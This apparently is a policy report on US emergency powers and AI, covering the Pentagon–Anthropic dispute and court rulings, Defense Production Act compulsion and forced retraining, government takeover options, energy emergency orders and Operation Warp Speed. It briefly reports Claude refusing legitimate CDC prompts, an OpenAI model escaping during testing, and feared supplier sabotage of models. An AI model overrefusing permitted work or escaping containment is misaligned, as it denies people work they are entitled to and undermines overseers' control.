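Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help. Hegseth soon announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

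The formal designations followed in early March. Hegseth used two procurement laws, from 2010 and 2018, that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from sensitive information systems. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. The company estimated that if the measures stayed in force, it would lose at least half of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

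### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2010 law. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

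Lin made her decision final on August 27, ruling that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. A company that claims retaliation must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action and that the action would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing anyway.

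Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling" when he announced the boycott. In a four-page memorandum, the only detailed justification for the designation, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had been in place for about two years, and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin found no evidence of this.

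She also found the security argument weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But once the military has a copy of the model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or switch it off. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with the next version. Lin saw no reason to expect sabotage, and noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

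CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that the ruling permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures. The Pentagon could still buy from other suppliers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

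The D.C. Circuit took that uncertainty much more seriously. On September 25 it upheld the designation under the 2018 law in a two-to-one vote. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and the judges noted that the military cannot keep using an old one forever. They accepted that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

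Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read it to mean deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing limits in its contract.

The two courts disagree most directly about why the government acted. The February 24 ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation, since Hegseth tied the punishment to the contract term before Amodei publicly refused. But a disagreement over two uses of a model does not explain why a company that sells office software to the Army should have to stop buying Claude. Lin's explanation fits the boycott better, and the D.C. Circuit majority's fits the narrower exclusion from military systems.

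| | Designation under the 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Who can pose a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product |
| Ruling | Struck down August 27, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott | Upheld September 25, by two votes to one |
| Effect | The government may not enforce these measures | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them |

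Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the majority had given the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had separately appealed Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

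### A risk and a necessity

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, because a supply-chain designation implies that a product is too dangerous to use, while a DPA order would imply that the government needs it. Lin took the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. She noted that the government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, and that the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it in April.

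However, a supplier can be both valuable and risky. An army that depends on a single factory for a vital part has more reason to worry that the owner will stop deliveries. The Pentagon could honestly have thought both that Claude was the best model available and that Anthropic's control over future versions was a danger.

The remedies still conflict. An army that distrusts a supplier can replace it or take it over, but forcing the supplier to keep building the product gives a resentful company a chance to commit the sabotage the army says it fears.

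### Can the DPA compel a product a company does not sell?

A rated order for priority access to Claude would have been legally routine, but the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted it on different terms. According to Rozenshtein, whether the Act allows this would depend on two questions: whether the government can use the Act to demand something a company does not already sell, and whether Claude without its usage limits is a different product from the one Anthropic sells.

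Federal emergency and homeland security officials have said that the government can use the Defense Production Act to require a company to make something it has never sold. The Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts that he or she finds them capable of performing, and General Motors was capable of making ventilators even though it had never sold them.

James Baker, the former military appeals judge, thinks Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant such a drastic power. Commerce's rules partly support him, because they normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. The major questions doctrine would also help the company. The government could reply that the Act supports compulsion better than a law about foreign transactions supports tariffs, because Congress obviously meant the Act to let presidents give orders to industry.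 A court would probably be more willing to uphold an order to make a small change to an existing product than an order to invent a new one.

### Is a model without usage limits the same product?

The facts in the California case help the government here. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave well, running safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and making customers agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the usage policy, which was just a promise in a contract, and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. Dropping the two limits would not have changed the software.

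Anthropic could respond that its usage policy defines what it is selling. The policy rules out applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". A company that makes car tires might refuse to sell them to someone who planned to put them on an aircraft. This argument is fairly strong for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic doubted that Claude could do the job, but weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic worried partly that Claude would be too effective.

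The government could also get around the usage policy in two ways. Commerce could override the company's right to refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, or the president could use the allocation power and set the conditions. Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who led the 2024 review of existing powers over frontier AI, thinks neither side has an easy case. Rozenshtein finds that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

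A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest, because willful refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a judge to block the order. Judges can sometimes do so within days.

### Forced retraining

New contract terms might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted, because a model's training can also make it refuse requests. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

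Suppose a company did not want to fix such a problem, and the government ordered it to retrain the model. Retraining would change the model's weights and behavior, so the result would look much more like a new product. The government could still cite the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of critical technology. But a court would have to accept that Congress meant this phrase to cover rewriting a product against its maker's wishes.

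The nearest precedents are two disputes over locked iPhones in 2015 and 2016. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI make unlimited guesses at the passcode of one attacker's phone. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case when it found another way into the phone. In a drug case in Brooklyn, a different magistrate judge refused to make Apple extract data from a phone, even though Apple already could. He found that the government was asking for a power Congress had chosen not to give it.

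Both requests relied on the All Writs Act, a law from 1789 that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. That law does not mention forcing companies to make things, but the DPA does allow compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position with an AI company than it had with Apple. It would also be asking for far more, because retraining can change how a model responds to every user of that version, while Apple could have limited its software to a single phone.

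Apple also argued that code is speech and that the government could not make it write a message it disagreed with, but no court decided the point. An AI company could make a similar argument about training, since it chooses which values a model should express. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that a social media company can be exercising free speech when it chooses which posts to show. Several justices doubted that this would extend to every algorithm, and an AI developer often cannot predict what its model will write. The argument seems strongest where a company has published the principles it trains a model to follow and the government orders it to train against them.

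Even if the government won in court, it would have trouble checking the company's work. An inspector can count ventilators, but it is much harder to tell whether researchers did their best to retrain a model, particularly if the model passes the tests and later performs badly in the field.

The government might prefer to take the weights and have someone else retrain them. But the DPA's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. Another law lets the government use a patented invention without permission and pay for it later, but that does not help much with weights that a company keeps secret on its own servers. Unless a company agreed to hand over its weights, the government would probably need a new law to take them.

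### Threats as leverage

An official may not need to win any of these arguments. Baker observes that a company may agree just because a power is available, even if no one invokes it. Legal uncertainty can even help the government. A company can ignore the threat if it is sure an order would be illegal, but if it has a 40% chance of losing, it must consider prison terms for its executives and the loss of its government business.

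The dispute with Anthropic is mixed evidence for this. Anthropic kept its two limits despite the threat. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too, but some of these companies may have had no objection to the terms. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater".

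The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes future threats more credible. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Defense Secretary's demands or risk being designated too. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, raised a similar concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) about a wider definition of risk and greater uncertainty for contractors. Almost every software company decides what its product will do in the next version, so if that is enough to make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon can choose which suppliers to designate.

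This form of pressure works best on companies that need the government's business or goodwill, and it can only make them agree to things they are able to do. It also requires some restraint from officials; the threats against Anthropic became much harder to defend in court after Trump and Hegseth explained them on social media.

### From priority access to ownership

Governments can control a company in many ways without buying it. Priority access is the mildest, because the company keeps its product and its other customers. Contract conditions go further. With the "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon asked each AI company to give up its say over how the military uses a model, but did not ask for a say over the company's other customers or research.

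The government can also put people inside a company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. When a foreign owner controls a defense contractor, the Pentagon can require American directors whom it has approved. Similar arrangements at an AI company might begin with officials who watch and report on the training of a new model. If officials could veto a training run, the government would have much of an owner's power without buying the company.

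Recent deals have come closer to ownership. In June 2025 the Trump administration approved the sale of U.S. Steel to a Japanese company on condition that the government receive a "golden share". It brings no profits, but it lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing some plants. Two months later the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants into shares, and did not ask for a board seat. The golden share gives the government more control than the much larger investment in Intel.

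The most extreme option is a single national project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a president might try to create such a project with the Defense Production Act (DPA). The government would require companies to accept contracts for the project and would allocate so much computing power to it that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would stay privately owned, but the result would resemble nationalization. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that lawyers dispute whether the Act would allow this without approval from Congress or the courts.

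The best argument for such a project is security. Research by RAND, an American think tank, suggests that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing their weights unless their own government helps. The main argument against it is that a single project puts the power to make mistakes in one place. Competing companies can expose each other's failures, and officials who run a project have less reason to stop it than officials who regulate one. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants Congress to create a board of technical experts that could refuse permission to train a new model, and wants technical staff to be able to trigger an emergency pause.

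### The telephone lines and the atom

The United States has taken over private communications networks in several wars. Abraham Lincoln took military possession of the telegraph lines in 1862, and the Navy took over commercial radio stations in April 1917. In July 1918, with telegraph workers threatening to strike, Congress authorized Woodrow Wilson to take control of the telephone and telegraph systems. Wilson put them under the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, who had wanted public ownership for years.

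Daily life in the industry changed less than one might expect. The companies kept their owners and most of their managers, and AT&T, the dominant company, negotiated payments that protected its dividends. Burleson raised long-distance rates and removed the head of the Postal Telegraph company for resisting his orders. A few days after the war ended, the government extended its control to undersea cables. In 1919 the Supreme Court declined to question Wilson's judgment that the takeover was necessary.

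The government could not control the workforce as easily. In April 1919 thousands of telephone operators in New England went on strike, cut off most of the region's service and won a raise within a week. By then the takeover was unpopular, and Congress returned the lines to their owners at the end of July.

The government's monopoly on nuclear technology lasted much longer. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that could produce that material. The Act banned private patents on nuclear weapons and made information about them secret from the moment anyone produced it, even if they worked outside the government. Congress let private companies build and own reactors from 1954, and own nuclear fuel from 1964.

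The government had hardly any private industry to seize, because the Army had already paid for the laboratories and factories during the war. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide continued to run major sites under contract. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union, which had help from wartime spies, from testing its own bomb in 1949.

Like AT&T in 1918, a frontier AI company has private owners and a huge number of ordinary customers. But the telephone was a mature technology, and the Post Office only had to keep it working for a year. The nuclear program is a better comparison for the secrecy and danger of the work, but the government was in charge of it from the start. The government has never taken over a private research laboratory in a fast-moving field and kept it at the forefront of that field.

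Both precedents also rested on new laws. Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without one, and lost in court. Section 706 of the Communications Act still lets a president take over wire communications in wartime, but the section doesn't fit an AI laboratory well.

### What makes AI hard or easy to seize

Employees may be the biggest obstacle. The DPA does not cover employment contracts, so researchers who oppose a takeover can resign. Tech employees have shown they are willing to use this power. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board reversed its decision within days. During the iPhone dispute, The New York Times reported that some Apple engineers might quit rather than write the software the FBI wanted. In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of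 Anthropic, their competitor.

Many researchers at these companies are also foreign citizens, who would have difficulty getting a security clearance. The government lost many leading scientists soon after the war ended in 1945, when they left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos for universities, but this did less harm because they had already built the bomb. An AI project that lost its best people halfway through might fall behind its competitors in months.

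Cost is another obstacle, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). A president could not pay that much without money from Congress. Millions of customers would also have to decide whether to keep trusting a government-controlled product, and foreign customers would be the first to leave.

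In other ways, AI is easier to seize than a telephone network. Frontier models run in a fairly small number of very large data centers, many of which belong to a few cloud companies. Anthropic depends heavily on Amazon and Google, and OpenAI has long relied on Microsoft. An official could therefore approach the data center's owner instead of the AI company. Cloud companies might be less willing to resist because they have many other interests in Washington.

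The weights are also easy to copy. The government could obtain a copy and let the company keep operating, which would attract less attention than a takeover and might require much less compensation. Grogan argues that a government with its own copy of a model no longer depends on the supplier's policies, finances or staff. The Pentagon was already partly in that position, since Anthropic could not switch off the versions of Claude on military systems.

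But a copy of a model's weights goes out of date as Anthropic trains new models to replace old ones, and the Pentagon told the courts that it needed the new models too. A government that wants to stay at the frontier needs the people, data and computing power to train new models, as well as the weights.

That could change if models take over more of the research. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a national project might use AI to speed up its work, and recommends firm limits on how much authority these systems receive. As AI becomes able to do more of the work, a government has less reason to fear a mass resignation. Researchers may have only a few years in which threatening to leave could still influence how the government uses AI.

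## Have emergency powers been used to speed AI up?

So far, emergency powers have helped AI mainly through the power grid. Since 2025 the Trump administration has used them to keep old power plants open and to promise several hundred million dollars to coal, gas and transmission projects. Officials have sometimes cited AI's electricity demand as a reason, but none of these orders sent power or money to a particular AI company. The clearest case of a government using a catastrophe to speed up a technology is the American vaccine program of 2020.

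### The energy emergency and AI

The White House's January 20 order, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), never mentions AI or data centers. It comes closest when it warns of high demand for energy "to power the next generation of technology". Most of the text is about high prices, hostile foreign powers and the previous administration's policies.

Many readers took Donald Trump's energy emergency as AI policy. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* (2025) states that he declared it because the grid could not deliver what AI needs. But the order's definition of energy does not fit that explanation well. It covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals, but leaves out wind and solar power, which developers can often build faster than a gas or nuclear plant. An administration that only wanted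 more electricity for data centers would have had little reason to exclude them.

The order also changed less than its title suggests. It directed agencies to look for emergency powers they already had, including shortcuts in the rules on wetlands and endangered species. In April 2025 the Interior Department responded with procedures that cut some environmental reviews to about 14 days and the most thorough ones to about 28. The order itself activated only one dormant emergency statute, a law on military construction. Agencies that wanted to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) had to send the president a recommendation.

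### Orders to keep power plants running

The Energy Secretary's emergency power over electricity comes from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act and dates from 1935. It covers almost any temporary change to the grid, and the Secretary can use it during a war, during a shortage, or after a sudden increase in demand. An order that conflicts with environmental rules can last up to 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it.

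The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events that led to such orders between 2000 and October 1, 2026, of which 23 involved weather. Typically, a grid operator expected a heat wave or storm and asked for permission to run plants beyond their pollution limits. A 2023 order in Texas covered just four hours on each of two days.

In May 2025 the Energy Department began to use the power differently. Eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to stay open, although state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure. By June 2026 the department had done the same for six more plants, five of which burn coal. The grid operators do not appear to have asked for any of these orders.

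The Department of Energy issued more than 80 orders under section 202(c), counting renewals, between May 2025 and mid-November 2026. Its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists 68 of them, 21 of which kept retiring plants available. Most of the others dealt with storms, heat waves and Puerto Rico's fragile grid. The department issued another order, for a Florida coal plant, on November 30.

Electricity customers generally pay for these orders. IEEFA, a research institute that favors a shift away from fossil fuels, estimated that the orders for coal plants had cost customers at least an extra $300 million by mid-May 2026, and that the total was growing by more than $30 million a month. At that rate, it would have reached about $480 million by mid-November. The Campbell plant's owner says it has spent more than $300 million to keep the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues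 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*).

### Were the plants kept open for AI?

The best evidence that AI was a motive is a forecast the department published in July 2025. The department expected American electricity demand to grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, with 50 of them coming from data centers. If many old plants closed and few new ones opened, the grid would be short of power for 817 hours a year, compared with about eight now. The department added that grid operators would not let this happen, and described the shortfall as AI and data center growth that could not take place. By the department's own account, then, losing the plants would limit data center growth more than it would cause blackouts in people's homes.

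The Energy Department has also cited data center growth in defending individual orders, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. But Utility Dive also reported that in January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a council that advises the government on coal, "The goal is to stop the political closure of coal plants."

The orders preserve little capacity compared with AI's expected needs. In April 2026 they were keeping about 4.4 gigawatts open, according to the trade magazine POWER (2026), which is less than a tenth of the growth the department expects from data centers alone. These plants were already on the grid, so keeping them open prevents a loss of supply but doesn't add any. In *The President and the Power Grid*, Klass and Owen (2026) point out that the federal government also built new sources of supply during the wars of the early 20th century.

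The plants can still matter on particular days. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, two Indiana units that would otherwise have closed produced more than 285 megawatts each day. But their electricity goes into the regional grid, where a data center is one customer among many, and nobody can direct it to a chosen user.

Section 202(c) can also give other customers priority over AI companies. Since January 2026 the department has let several grid operators have data centers and other large sites run their backup generators as a last resort before or during the most serious grade of power emergency. A data center that runs on its own generators leaves more grid power for everyone else. It is unclear how often operators have done this.

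The legal basis for keeping the plants open is now in doubt. On September 11, 2026, in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*, the D.C. Circuit threw out one of the Campbell orders. It held that section 202(c) covers risks of substantial harm that need immediate action by the department in particular, and that long-term supply planning belongs to the states. The department renewed its order for a plant in Washington state the same day, and in November it issued a seventh order for Campbell. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reports that a group of states led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling came "at a hard moment for the grid".

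If the ruling stands, the department will find it hard to treat years of growth in data center demand as an emergency. A cyberattack that suddenly disabled power plants would be much easier to treat as one. The department could then order other plants to run, and data centers would benefit along with hospitals and homes.

### How Title III funds production

Title III of the DPA lets the government use money instead of orders. It can give grants or loans, buy equipment, or sign a purchase commitment, which is a promise to buy goods that do not exist yet. A manufacturer with such a promise can more easily borrow money for a factory.

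Under section 303 of the Act, the president must normally determine three things before the government spends money this way:

- The product is an industrial resource, material or critical technology essential to national defense.
- American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without the president's help.
- Purchases, purchase commitments or other support under the section are the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

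Other requirements include notice to Congress and an additional check on projects above $50 million. The president can waive all of these during a national emergency or to avert a shortage that would severely impair national defense.

The five determinations of April 20, 2026 concern the grid, coal, natural gas, petroleum and large-scale energy infrastructure. The grid determination, the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), covers equipment such as transformers, transmission lines, substations and circuit breakers. It makes the three findings in detail, then waives the requirement to make them, citing the energy emergency and a threatened shortage. The waiver may protect the spending if a court rejects one of the findings.

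Neither the grid determination nor the fifth determination, the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), mentions data centers or AI. The grid determination lists war, disaster and economic disruption as the dangers of an inadequate grid, and the fifth covers almost any large energy project. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-08* (2026), on coal, however, argues that the country needs coal power for military bases, industrial expansion and "emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence".

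Electrical transformers are probably more useful to AI companies than coal mines, because utilities need them to connect new data centers to the grid. But utilities were already short of them before the AI boom. Joe Biden signed a similar determination on transformers in June 2022, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* notes, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Where the money went

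A determination does not provide money. Congress had set aside $1 billion for the DPA in the July 2025 budget law, and a White House official told reporters that the Energy Department needed the determinations to spend that money. Northey and Marshall's *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid* (2026) quotes the research firm ClearView Energy Partners, which doubted that paying for things like engineering and permits would be enough to get large projects built.

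By late October the department had announced up to $592 million for four sets of projects, about five-sixths of it for coal, based on the amounts in Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

| Project | Announced support | Likely benefit to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades at 13 coal plants | Up to $425 million | Indirect, through the general power supply |
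| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million | None obvious, since the coal goes abroad |
| Transmission lines for Appalachian Power | Up to $50 million | About 290 megawatts of extra capacity, shared by all customers in parts of Virginia and West Virginia |
| Constitution Pipeline, from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million | Indirect, through gas for power plants |
| Oil refinery in Tyler, Texas | Not announced | None obvious |

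Even the transmission project is small compared with AI's demand for power. The largest data center campuses now under construction will each need a gigawatt or more, over three times the capacity the project adds.

Roll Call's article also raises the possibility that the administration chose projects to help Republicans in the November 2026 elections. Wright announced the pipeline money alongside Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman in a very close race, and the Virginia money alongside another Republican whose seat looked vulnerable. Vice President JD Vance announced support for the Texas refinery while campaigning for the Republican Senate candidate. In April, Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had accused Trump of using the Act for "politically favored fossil fuel projects".

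The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that politics decided which projects got money. The pipeline was already central to the administration's energy plans, and governments of both parties like to announce spending before elections. Testing the charge would require knowing which projects the department turned down and why. That is difficult to find out because Congress, limited in what it can put in a budget bill, gave no further instructions for the $1 billion, and Trump waived the Act's usual requirements.

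### The Iran war

The war with Iran gave the administration new reasons to use the DPA. Fuel prices were already high when Trump signed the April determinations, according to Axios' *Trump invokes Cold War law in move to boost energy supply*. An energy industry official told Northey and Marshall that the administration was following "don't let a good crisis go to waste". ClearView thought the determinations had more to do with rising prices than with the war itself.

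In September, after the June memorandum that let munitions suppliers coordinate, Trump signed an order letting Interior Secretary Doug Burgum offer financial incentives to industry. Wright had received similar powers in March. To raise oil output, Trump formally determined in October that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defense (Jeyaretnam 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*).

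The Pentagon also requested $30.4 billion for the DPA for the 2027 budget year, nearly 100 times what Congress had provided for 2026. Almost all of that money depended on Congress passing another special budget bill.

These wartime measures put weapons and fuel first. Some may make electricity more expensive for AI companies. If new pipelines and terminals let producers export more gas, American power plants will have to compete with foreign buyers for it. A war can therefore expand a president's use of the DPA without speeding AI up much, unless officials decide that the military is short of AI.

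### Aid for AI and aid for energy

One way to separate AI policy from energy policy is to ask whether the government would probably have acted without the AI boom. By that test, most of the measures since 2025 are energy policy. Trump promised in his 2016 campaign to save coal plants, and the shortage of electrical transformers began before ChatGPT was released. Growing demand from data centers gave officials a better argument for policies they already favored.

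Biden's DPA funding for circuit boards and advanced chip packaging in 2023 came closer to helping AI directly, although those products also go into cars, phones and weapons. The most direct federal help for data centers came in July 2025, when Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large ones and make federal land available to them. The order relied mainly on ordinary permitting and land laws and did not need emergency powers.

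Energy policy can still benefit AI when that isn't its purpose. Extra power is most valuable in places like Virginia, where data centers are waiting to connect and would benefit from a cheaper or more reliable grid. But no public evidence shows that any particular data center opened sooner because of a section 202(c) order or a Title III grant. Most of the money arrived too recently to have had that effect.

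### Operation Warp Speed

On May 15, 2020, about two months after COVID-19 shut down much of the country, the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, run jointly by the health and defense departments. They aimed to have hundreds of millions of vaccine doses ready by early 2021, although developing a new vaccine often took ten years or more.

The government had committed about $18 billion by that autumn. It backed six vaccines based on three technologies, with two companies working on each technology, so that one failure would not ruin the program. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development and $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Pfizer paid for its own research, but the government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine. Priority orders under the DPA helped manufacturers get scarce supplies.

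A company normally finishes one stage of vaccine testing before it pays for the next, and waits for good results before it produces the vaccine in bulk. Warp Speed paid companies to overlap the early stages of human trials, run some animal studies at the same time, and begin large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose its money and the company would throw the doses away.

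The program kept the large final trials. Moderna tested its vaccine on about 30,000 volunteers and Pfizer on about 44,000, and each gave half its volunteers a placebo. Independent boards monitored the results. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson paused their trials that autumn after volunteers fell ill. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a vaccine to be at least 50% effective and at least half of the volunteers to be followed for two months after their last dose. The White House resisted the two-month rule, which made authorization before the November election very unlikely, but the FDA published it.

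Regulators accepted less evidence than usual on how long protection lasted and on slow-developing side effects. They normally ask for about six months of follow-up before full approval. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, 2020, and Moderna's a week later. Both were about 95% effective in the trials. Two of the six vaccines, AstraZeneca's and the one from Sanofi and GSK, never came into use in the United States.

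Money was not the only reason the vaccines were developed so quickly. Scientists had worked on the technology behind the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines for decades, and had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. The virus was also spreading so widely that enough trial participants soon caught it to compare the vaccine and placebo groups.

### What would carry over to AI

The purchasing methods would be fairly easy to apply to AI. After a major cyberattack, for example, the government could promise to buy AI tools that find and repair flaws in the software of hospitals and utilities. It could support several companies, as Warp Speed did, and pay only for tools that passed its tests. Title III already allows such commitments, though Congress would have to provide the money.

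Government funding like Operation Warp Speed's would make less difference to the development of frontier models than it did to vaccines. Vaccine makers were reluctant to build factories that might turn out to be useless, and the government's money persuaded them to build. The largest technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI in 2026. They are more likely to run short of electricity, chips and permits than of investment, so a similar program for frontier AI would probably look like the energy measures on a much larger scale.

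The parallel approach would also be riskier for AI. Early vaccine production put only money at risk, because an untested vaccine cannot hurt anyone while it sits in a warehouse. A trained model can do harm before its release if someone steals it or if it escapes during testing, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026. A government that wanted to save time safely could have outside testers examine a model throughout its training instead of waiting until training ends.

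AI is also harder to test than a vaccine. A vaccine trial counts how many people fall ill in each group, and the FDA had decades of experience in judging the results. No comparable test shows whether an AI model is safe. The FDA also had the legal power to refuse a vaccine, and used its position to resist political pressure in the weeks before an election. No American agency has the same authority over AI models, so a president who copied Warp Speed today would need Congress to grant it.

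## What can courts and Congress stop?

Courts have overruled presidents during wars and a pandemic, usually because no law clearly allowed what the president had done. However, a ruling can take months. Congress can end a declared emergency at any time, but without the president's agreement it needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and no attempt to end an emergency has reached that.

### Truman and the steel mills

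The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That spring, about 560,000 steelworkers were preparing to strike for higher pay. Their union had already put off the strike for three months. President Harry Truman thought a stoppage would endanger the American troops fighting in Korea, because almost all weapons contain steel. On April 8, a few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf.

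Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that Truman could have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to send the workers back for 80 days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto. The Defense Production Act (DPA) still had a procedure for taking property, which the government called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Truman relied instead on what his lawyers called the president's inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe. He reported the seizure to Congress twice, and Congress took no action.

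The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three. In the majority opinion (FindLaw, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*), Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act allowed the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have. The president's command of the armed forces did not extend to labor disputes at home. Truman gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike for 53 days and won roughly what they had asked for.

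### Jackson's three categories

Judges now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson thought a president's power depended on what Congress had done, and distinguished three situations:

- The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Presidential power is then at its greatest, and a challenger will usually lose.
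- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
- The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then "at its lowest ebb", and the president can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with the problem. He was especially hostile to the argument that the war itself gave Truman extra power at home. If a president could send troops abroad without asking Congress, and then use their needs to justify controlling domestic industry, he could create his own authority. The same objection would apply if a president cited the 2026 war with Iran, which Congress did not authorize, as a constitutional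 basis for taking over an AI company.

### An order to halt large training runs

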